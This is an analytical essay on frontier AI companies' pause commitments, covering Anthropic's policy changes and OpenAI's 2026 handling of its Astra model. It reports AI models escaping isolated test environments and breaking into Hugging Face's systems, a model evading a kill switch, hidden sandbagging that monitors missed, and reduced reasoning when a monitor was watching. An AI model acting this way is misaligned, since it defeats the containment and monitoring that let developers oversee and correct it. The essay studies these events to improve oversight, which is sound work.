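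GovAI's reviewers started out rather negative and became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company would not follow. They preferred openly dropping the clause to keeping it and relying on the exception, which would have given Anthropic a reason to understate how much risk it was adding. But they thought the change made the company more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would attract less public scrutiny than breaking an explicit promise. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own policies without adding the new reports.

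Anthropic has a defence in the policy's text, which had included the exception from the start and had made it broad since October 2024. But the critics have the better case about what Anthropic led people to believe. The company printed the commitment in bold in 2023 and was still calling the policy a public commitment in 2025. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it.

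The exception set conditions for lowering a safeguard, but Anthropic could avoid them by rewriting the policy. Under version 3.0, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so it can announce a weaker commitment and start relying on it the same day. A firmer clause would require several months' notice and forbid any weakening while one of the company's models was inside the buffer.

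### When a lone pause lowers the risk

Both sides make assumptions about how rivals would respond to a pause. An invented example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose developers A and B are about to pass a tripwire without adequate safeguards. If both go ahead, A's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has a 5 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent.

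If A pauses and B continues alone, B's risk rises to 8 percent, perhaps because A's safety research stops and B no longer has a careful competitor to match. If A's pause leads B to pause too, both build safeguards and the total risk falls to 1 percent. If B follows with probability *p*, the expected risk after A pauses is *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 8 = 8 − 7*p* percent. That is lower than 6.9 percent when *p* is greater than 1.1/7, or about 16 percent.

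This threshold is quite low because a joint pause removes much more risk than a lone pause adds. But it is very sensitive to the other numbers.

| Change to the example | A's pause lowers the risk if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| No change | 16% |
| A's own model carries a 4% risk | 0%, so pausing always helps |
| B's risk rises only to 6% when A pauses | 0%, so pausing always helps |
| B's risk rises to 12% when A pauses | 46% |
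| A joint pause lowers the total only to 4% | 28% |
| If A keeps going, there is a 20% chance of a joint pause anyway | 33% |

Karnofsky's main disagreement is over *p*. He wrote in February 2026 that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. He expected a pause to make Anthropic look deluded and alarmist, and to help its rivals raise money and recruit. He also thought that the leading company can most credibly propose a joint pause, so a company that stops may lose its chance to arrange one later. The last row of the table represents that argument. Anthropic's claim that careless developers would set the pace is about B's risk after A pauses, and implies that this risk is 8 percent or more.

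The critics have reason to dispute the risks assigned to both A and B. One of them objected that "cautious" describes what a company does, so a developer that matches a reckless rival's speed stops being the cautious one. A's risk would then be closer to B's. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's race to build more powerful systems induces others to race as well. If so, A causes some of B's 5 percent risk, and B's risk might fall when A stops. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) concedes part of this, saying that being ahead "also accelerates the field," but maintains that a leading company can still pull others towards safer practices more strongly than one that is behind.

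People who doubt that a pause would produce the missing safeguards would question the 1 percent figure. Karnofsky estimates that defences against state-backed thieves could take years to build, so a joint pause of a few months might leave most of that risk in place.

The evidence about *p* changed during 2026. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By late July, after OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman was saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition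 for pacing and that OpenAI had paused its own training after the breach. These events make a figure above 16 percent easier to defend than it was in February, though they don't show that OpenAI would stop because Anthropic did.

Amodei now wants to slow AI development, but he still calls stopping or pausing it infeasible and undesirable. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that he meant the November delay to encourage other companies to call for a larger halt. That plan makes sense only if *p* is well above zero.

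In the example, A decides whether to pause when the time comes, whereas a pause clause commits A in advance. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but does not trust himself to define them beforehand. If A leaves the decision until later, however, it will have a new model to sell and a strong incentive to believe that B would never follow. An advance commitment may also raise *p*, because B knows what A will do and can prepare to match it.

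When two companies each promise to pause if the other does, each can wait for the other, and both keep training. Anthropic's promise to match competitors that have strong safeguards has this weakness. If every developer made the same promise and none yet had such safeguards, none would have to delay.

One side has to pause first, and a time limit makes that less risky. Suppose A promises to stop training for six weeks at the tripwire, and to extend the pause only if B joins. If B refuses, A resumes slightly behind, and the total risk rises from 6.9 to perhaps 7.1 percent. A's initial pause then lowers the expected risk if *p*, the probability that B joins, is above 0.2/6.1, or about 3 percent.

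## Checking whether a commitment was kept: OpenAI's Astra model in 2026

People who argue about whether an AI company kept its word often have different versions of its policy in mind, or attribute a delay to the policy when something else caused it. Answering six questions in order avoids most of this confusion.

1. Which policy was in force that day, and what was its exact wording? Companies revise these documents, so the person judging needs a dated copy.
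2. What evidence did the company have that the model had reached the trigger, and when did it get that evidence?
3. Which safeguards did the policy require at that point?
4. What did the company stop, and for how long? A halt to "development" could mean one training run or all work on the model.
5. What ended the pause? A company can bend a condition more easily if it wrote it during the pause.
6. Who outside the company checked?

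Anyone can read a published policy, but the company supplies most of the other answers, including the dates. A careful judge notes which answers have no source besides the company.

OpenAI's Astra is a good case for checking whether a commitment was kept, because the company published a lot about the model and its framework had a clause for this situation. The main difficulty is that two separate events happened within a few weeks. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into some of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Then, on August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber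 capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in.

### The wording in force on August 7

The second version of the Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, was still in force. OpenAI's August 7 announcement repeated the framework's definition of Critical almost word for word.

A model would reach Critical for cybersecurity if it could, without human help, find and exploit zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) of every severity in many well-protected, important systems. It would also reach Critical if it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

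At the Critical level, OpenAI had to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Another passage required extra safeguards during development for any model that had reached Critical or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, whether or not the company planned a release.

But OpenAI had not written the Critical standard when it published the framework. It expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, but almost sixteen months later it had not. The company therefore had to work out what its rule required while the model was in development.

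The clause was also loosely drafted. It did not define "further development", and it made the halt depend on whether the company had specified safeguards. A company can do that quickly, but the danger depends on whether the safeguards work. The 2023 version was stricter on this point, because the safeguards first had to bring the model's rating down.

### The evidence for the rating

OpenAI reached its August conclusion overnight, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It published no scores at the time, so outsiders could not assess the finding. On September 1 it confirmed the Critical rating, and two days later it published the fullest evidence in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last two tests.

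| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Working out how software functions without its source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Breaking software like that used inside OpenAI | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| Long attack exercises, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected this score was inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different published flaw from memory. So the company built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than Sol on these, and it also found and used two flaws nobody had reported.

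The most direct evidence came from two long trials in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra for safety but gave it no ideas. In one, Astra broke out of a widely used browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they asked for an attack on the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the other trial, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

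These trials fit the definition well, except that it says "many", and a browser and an operating system are only two targets. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of its seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used those results to argue that Astra was only High. It didn't, and its finding deserves some extra trust because it went against the company's commercial interest.

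OpenAI deserves less credit for the timing. By September 1, when it confirmed the rating, it had already restarted its largest training run, and in the same announcement it declared Astra's safeguards good enough for release. Anything OpenAI stopped because of the rating, it stopped in August, when the rating was still only a possibility. A buffer is supposed to work this way. Anthropic's precautionary activation of ASL-3 in 2025 was similar, except that Anthropic had written its standard beforehand.

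The system card also reports that when OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests and hide that it was doing so, the company's monitors usually missed it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried this by itself, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This weakens any finding that a model is below a threshold, including OpenAI's own findings that Astra was below Critical for biology and below High for AI research. It doesn't cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't fake a working attack by trying less hard.

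### Required safeguards and actual safeguards

On August 7 OpenAI listed stricter controls for its more capable models. The controls included isolated test environments, less access to networks and tools, better protection for model weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet these requirements and continued the rest.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. However, the framework used the word "halt". Read strictly, it required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra until it had written a Critical standard. OpenAI did not do that. It could reply that it had specified the necessary controls by the time of the announcement, so work that met them could continue.

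The strict reading fits the wording better, since the clause has no exception for work that is already secure. OpenAI's reading makes more practical sense, because stopping a well-isolated safety test of Astra would have protected nobody. OpenAI's safety and security leaders told reporters that the company had followed its procedure. By its own account, the company met the requirement for stronger safeguards during development. Whether it halted development is much more doubtful, and neither of its August announcements included a finished Critical standard, which would have ended the duty to halt.

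OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) explained the monitoring. Automatic detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor some training and testing with tools.

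OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. This figure covers only the running of models under monitoring, not all of the company's computing. Because computing power was scarce, monitoring used capacity that OpenAI could otherwise have sold. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT tier.

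### What stopped, and what started again

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work that summer, for different reasons. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.

| What stopped | When | Reason OpenAI gave | What allowed it to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Straight after the Hugging Face break-in | The break-in | A more limited setup, then a check of each workload |
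| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, following the break-in | The break-in | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| Astra work that missed the new security requirements | From August 7 | A possible Critical capability | Moving each workload to a setup that met them |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The break-in and the possible Critical capability | New safety and security requirements |
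| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | A research model's limited access to the internet | Confidence that additional safeguards were in place |

The two-week pause seems to have begun before anyone at OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI made the pause public on August 18, eleven days after the Astra finding, in an announcement that cited both the break-in and Astra as reasons for its new measures. On September 1, it said more specifically that it had paused this training "for two weeks after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident". Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the company's first halt to July.

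The August 7 stop is the one that most clearly falls under the framework, and it is also the hardest to measure. On August 18 OpenAI said that "a significant number of workloads" were still paused. It gave no total or list, so an outsider can't tell whether the stop affected most of Astra's development or only the less important parts.

The largest run was on hold for at least the ten days between August 18 and August 28. OpenAI wrote new requirements during the hold and restarted the run after putting them in place. The requirements may well have been good, but nobody could check the restart against a condition set before the pause.

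### The restricted release

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical. The framework allowed the release if the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leaders decided that they did, on the recommendation of the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

The main restriction limited who could use the strongest cyber functions. Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get them at first. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, Astra completed 2.4 percent with its normal restrictions and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue. Security teams use such demonstrations to check which flaws are serious. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would also block some legitimate defensive work (Axios,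 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra attacking something without being asked. It built a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, with very hard tasks and a tempting target nearby. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the target in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that seeing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

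That warning matters because Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. In a test where OpenAI instructed Astra to attack, telling it that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor caught fewer of the attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. So the release depended heavily on monitoring actions, and OpenAI accepted that harm could occur before its monitors intervened.

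### The September pause and the missing rewrite

The pause that began on September 20 followed a research model gaining limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. It had no connection to a capability threshold. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later, well inside the target set in August. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the kill switch failed to stop the model.

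Even the length of this pause is uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, dates it from September 20 to October 1, which is eleven days. But the company announced it on September 25, and Condon describes the decision as coming hours after another disclosure that day, which would make the pause six days long. Perhaps some work stopped on September 20 and the rest later. A company could prevent such doubt by publishing a log of what it stopped and when.

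OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It abandoned the training run in which the incident had happened, but ChatGPT and its other public services ran as usual during the pause. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI resumed training three days later.

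OpenAI did strengthen its containment. In October, its *Securing our frontier model training environment* described training in offline environments that its own best models had tried to break out of. According to the November account, reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also introduced a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

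As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework it promised on August 18. In late September it was still working on a framework for its training practices. On November 10 the newest items on OpenAI's *Safety* news page were about a tool for stopping AI workloads and a cybersecurity model. The November account is useful because it describes what the company now does, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to anything when the next model reaches Critical.

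### Who checked

Several outside groups tested Astra before its release. Irregular measured its hacking ability, and the nonprofit SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology and some of its safeguards. Four private companies looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The UK's AI Security Institute studied how easily people could monitor the model, but had limited time and could not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent.

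The outside testers all examined the model or its filters. The system card names no outsider who reviewed whether OpenAI had stopped the right work in August or was ready to restart on August 28. Tests of a released model can show that it refuses dangerous requests, but they can't confirm that a training run stood idle for ten days.

OpenAI has since taken a step towards fixing this. On November 16, more than ten weeks after the release, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement includes a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, and rules for settling disputes and publishing results. Assessors with this access could confirm whether a pause took place, if OpenAI lets them investigate.

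### Did the tripwire work?

On a favourable reading, OpenAI named a dangerous capability years in advance, tested for it, announced the result within a day and accepted delays. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cyber concerns. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, and it described pausing as a competitive sacrifice when it proposed shared industry standards in November, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

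The less favourable reading is that the break-in forced OpenAI to stop, and OpenAI used the framework as a respectable reason. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) presented the August announcement as a response to a model's escape from its test environment. Siddiqui openly doubted that September's talk of a further voluntary slowdown would lead to much. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the planned rewrite as an admission that the company's rulebook was outdated.

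The dates favour the second reading for the training pauses. The two-week pause followed one incident and the September pause followed another, and both would presumably have happened even if OpenAI had never written a framework. But the tripwire did add some safeguards that the break-in alone would not have caused. After August 7, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, whereas the earlier rule covered only training and evaluation. It also put Astra work under its strictest security requirements and restricted the model's cyber functions on release. These safeguards are substantial, though much less than a halt to development.

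The complaint about the rewrite is weaker than it first looks. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, so the update was expected, though late. In August it said it aimed to connect its safeguards for training and release and to make the framework fit more capable models. Neither aim implies weaker rules. Critics still have some grounds for suspicion. When the 2025 version appeared, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected that the company no longer had to test models after fine-tuning them. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad to see the framework updated. People won't know whether the next version is stricter until they can compare the texts.

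The break-in also exposed a problem that better compliance would not have solved. Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical, was not involved, so models below that level had already broken into another company's systems. OpenAI had anticipated something like this in its framework, noting at the High level that a model able to get around sandboxes or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. But the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level only for "large-scale internal deployment", and the break-in happened during a test.

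A commitment could cover this with a trigger that doesn't depend on measuring a capability. If a company's model entered an outside system without permission, every run with similar access would stop, and each would restart only after an independent assessor had confirmed that the model's way out was closed. Such a clause would have applied to OpenAI in July, weeks before anyone had to decide whether Astra was Critical.

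## Deciding who declares that the trigger has been reached

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. It had applied its own definition to its own tests, and its leaders decided how to respond. The finding was inconvenient for OpenAI, but nobody could have forced the company to make it. The main criticism of if-then commitments is that a developer can stop keeping its promise whenever it wants if it words the threshold vaguely, runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the threshold afterwards.

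### Four powers in one company

The criticism concerns four powers: writing the threshold, testing models against it, interpreting the results, and amending the commitment. A company could give any of these to an outside party and keep the others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) leaves all four with the company, with some checks.

| Power | Who holds it at Anthropic | Main check |
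|---|---|---|
| Writing the threshold | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose it, and the board approves it | The board consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Testing | "Internal subject matter experts" | Feedback from colleagues, and usually from trusted outsiders |
| Interpreting the results | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | Outside review in a few cases |
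| Amending the threshold | The same people who write it | Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy and also makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application." One of the two people who propose the policy's wording therefore also decides what it means. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also left such judgements to people inside the company.

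A vague threshold gives much more power to whoever interprets the results. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold, and there are five defensible ways to analyse the evidence, each with a 70 percent chance of showing this. If the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one fails to show it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent. A company that would rather its model hadn't crossed the threshold can therefore usually find a defensible analysis to support that conclusion. Real analyses share data, which makes them less independent and lowers this chance, but the company can raise it by choosing which analyses to run.

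The power to amend a threshold matters most when a model is close to it. In May 2026, Anthropic reworded its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company said that its models might give attackers significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold, which requires a model to "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The models may not have crossed the old threshold either, since it set a higher level of harm. Anthropic says the new wording tracks the threat better, and it may be right. But the same people proposed the change and, three months later, judged that the models were below the new threshold.

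In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, any leading company will modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. He also expects companies to act when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. If he is right, companies will act on their own judgement, and the written threshold will add little to it.

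### What critics have made of this

Some critics objected in 2023 that responsible scaling policies ignored what other dangerous industries knew about managing risk. They compared the policies with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard from the International Organization for Standardization. An organisation that follows it first states how much risk, and of what kind, it will accept. It then looks systematically for risks, estimates them, reduces them until they meet the stated criteria, and reports the results. The critics argued that AI companies had skipped the first step and started by naming capabilities.

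A company that has never said how much risk it accepts has more control over the trigger, because it can raise a capability threshold without openly accepting more risk. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator requires that a reactor design have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of core damage, so an operator that wants to relax a safety rule has to show that the design still meets that figure.

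The same critics objected to escape clauses because every developer considers itself more responsible than its rivals and can therefore justify going ahead. They proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and risk experts to estimate the danger from models at each safety level. The company would then no longer interpret the results itself.

The panel would have as little data as anyone else who estimates these risks, but the critics replied that nuclear engineers had also started with little data and learned by making estimates. Even a rough figure from an independent panel would make it harder for a company to move a threshold quietly. Adopting ISO 31000 would not be enough, and the critics acknowledged that specialists in some other industries consider such standards very weak.

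Habryka argued that Anthropic's old policy never really made clear when the company would pause, because pausing depended on whether its leaders thought it was a good idea. If they didn't, they could change the policy. A defender of the policy replied that the text had stated the conditions clearly, and that whether the company might later change them was a separate matter.

Habryka is right that such a promise can't compel anyone, but it can still influence a company by exposing it to public criticism if it changes its mind. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards when its policy called for them, although it could have rewritten the policy instead. Those safeguards were within its means, however, and when the company faced requirements it considered impossible, it changed the policy and accepted the criticism.

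Another proposal, "retroactive" if-then commitments, would stop companies from moving thresholds by having them act as if they had written their commitments several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that developers should pause if an AI appeared to deceive people or to fake good behaviour. On this argument, models have since done such things or come close, so companies should now pause until safety researchers agree on safeguards and developers have put them in place.

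Nobody signed these commitments, so whoever proposes them can pick the triggers with hindsight. Some would also have been poor triggers. Anthropic did write one in 2023 about models copying themselves, and later decided that the ability did not call for stricter safeguards. A modest version would still be useful. A company could publish a list of every threshold it has dropped or reworded, and state in each risk assessment whether its current models would cross the old versions. It could still change its thresholds, but everyone would see what difference the changes had made.

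### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues tried to measure such weaknesses by scoring twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52 percent.

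Two of the most common gaps directly concern the trigger. Companies generally did not quantify the risk they would tolerate or specify the capability thresholds at which they would pause development. The percentages should not be given too much weight, because they depend on the choice of criteria, and those criteria come from the same tradition as the ISO 31000 critics. The gaps are easier to verify, because anyone can read the frameworks.

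### The case for keeping some discretion

The best argument for flexible wording comes from Anthropic's first year under its 2023 policy. The company found four ways it had fallen short of the letter of its rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced some placeholder tasks in an autonomy test without updating the policy. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish the promised sixfold buffer.

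Anthropic judged that none of these had added much risk. The late tests are a fair example of a rule working badly, because the extra three days allowed staff to get better performance out of the model, as a careful evaluator should. The company also concluded that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, so it stopped relying on tests specified beforehand.

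But its remedies also gave it more room. It extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six and dropped the figure for the buffer. A company that both breaks a rule and repairs it will tend to notice the ways in which the rule was too strict. (It did respond to the elicitation problem by tracking such gaps more systematically.)

Mowshowitz accepts that companies must sometimes be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never write strict ones. But he thinks loosening them should require a much stronger justification than it does now, particularly when a model is about to cross a threshold, and that a company should accept some real drawbacks to keep a rule that now seems foolish. This is because a company in a hurry to release a model will produce rationalisations, and nobody can reliably tell them from good reasons at the time.

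Defenders can also point to checks inside the company. Anthropic's staff can report possible violations anonymously and choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

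Employees are well placed to notice a bad decision, because they know the models and can see much of the evidence, but they are not fully independent, because the company pays them. Anthropic has also reduced what most of its employees can see. Since July 2026 it has only had to share the full text of its Risk Reports with 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material.

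Anthropic's board normally learns of a Risk Report only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. GovAI suggested that Anthropic require board sign-off before it deploys any model above a certain level of capability, which would add little burden. An outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but it does not judge whether the decisions were sound.

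### What Risk Reports reveal

Anthropic's Risk Reports contain the most substantial reasoning that any of these companies publishes. They cover released models, as well as models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. They must also describe any departures from the safeguards described in the previous report.

The August 2026 report shows how much this can reveal. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging that would have sent suspicious exchanges for review.

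When Anthropic searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. However, it had published its February report while the gap was still open, and the report had not considered the platforms. Anthropic has since raised its February assessment of the risk from very low to low, and it said the discovery made it more likely that other unknown problems of this kind exist.

This episode supports both sides. Anthropic published an embarrassing correction that nobody could have forced it to make. But the people with the most complete access had been wrong about their own safeguards for eleven months, and an outsider who read only the February report could not have known about the error.

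Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to review the draft section on misalignment. The model had access to internal messages, documents and code, and took 24 minutes. It wrote that the section was largely faithful but in one place more reassuring than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was unusually informative about how well its models were aligned. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair, though it did not have time to address them fully. A model can search a company's records far faster than a person can, but it can't judge independently whether models like itself are safe.

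### When Anthropic has to let someone else look

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version of the report omits information that a reasonable outside researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so.

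The first condition is circular because the review could become compulsory only after Anthropic concluded that a model had crossed the threshold, which is the conclusion outsiders most need to check. Since Anthropic's declaration of November 10, 2026, the requirement can apply. The company's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and the review will be compulsory if that report covers a model past the threshold and has important redactions.

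Even then, the reviewers comment only after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved the report and decided what to do. Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for their public comments within 30 days. The company says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and may require this later.

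Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, based on an unredacted copy. By then Anthropic had sent METR a revised version, and METR expected the changes to appear in the public text. So a reviewer with no formal power may still get a company to correct its work.

A second review, in May, was more critical. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. According to METR, the judgement about what the model could do rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.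 It also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. A wrong conclusion might have gone unchallenged for three months, which is a long time when new models arrive so often.

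The terms of these reviews have varied widely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But a veto can affect what reviewers write even if the company never uses it, and readers would not learn about a blocked review.

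Access improved in the autumn. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how METR used its new access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR interviewed staff and received training data and forecasts that outsiders had never seen. It estimated that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That range extends well to both sides of Anthropic's threshold, so even with excellent access, someone still had to judge whether the threshold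 had been reached.

The public saw much less than METR did. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean that readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. METR at least had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

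METR published its review on November 5. Early that week, as Cotra noted, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and five days after the review it declared the threshold met. This timing doesn't show that METR caused the change. Securities law may also have contributed, since it penalises companies for misleading investors, whereas nobody can penalise Anthropic under its own policy for declaring a threshold late.

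### Who could make the decision instead

The table compares five possible deciders. The powers of a regulator or an auditor would depend on the law or contract that grants them.

| Decider | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officer | Full | High | Low | Yes, usually with the chief executive |
| Board or trust | Mostly through management | Mixed | Partial | Yes for a board; for a trust, only if its rules provide it |
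| Auditor or nonprofit evaluator | Whatever the company agrees to | High, but in few organisations | Good if the company can't punish criticism | None, unless the commitment grants it |
| Government testing institute | Usually by agreement | High in some areas | Good, apart from national interests | Usually none |
| Regulator | Whatever the law compels | Takes time to build | Good, apart from politics and lobbying | Yes, if the law grants it |

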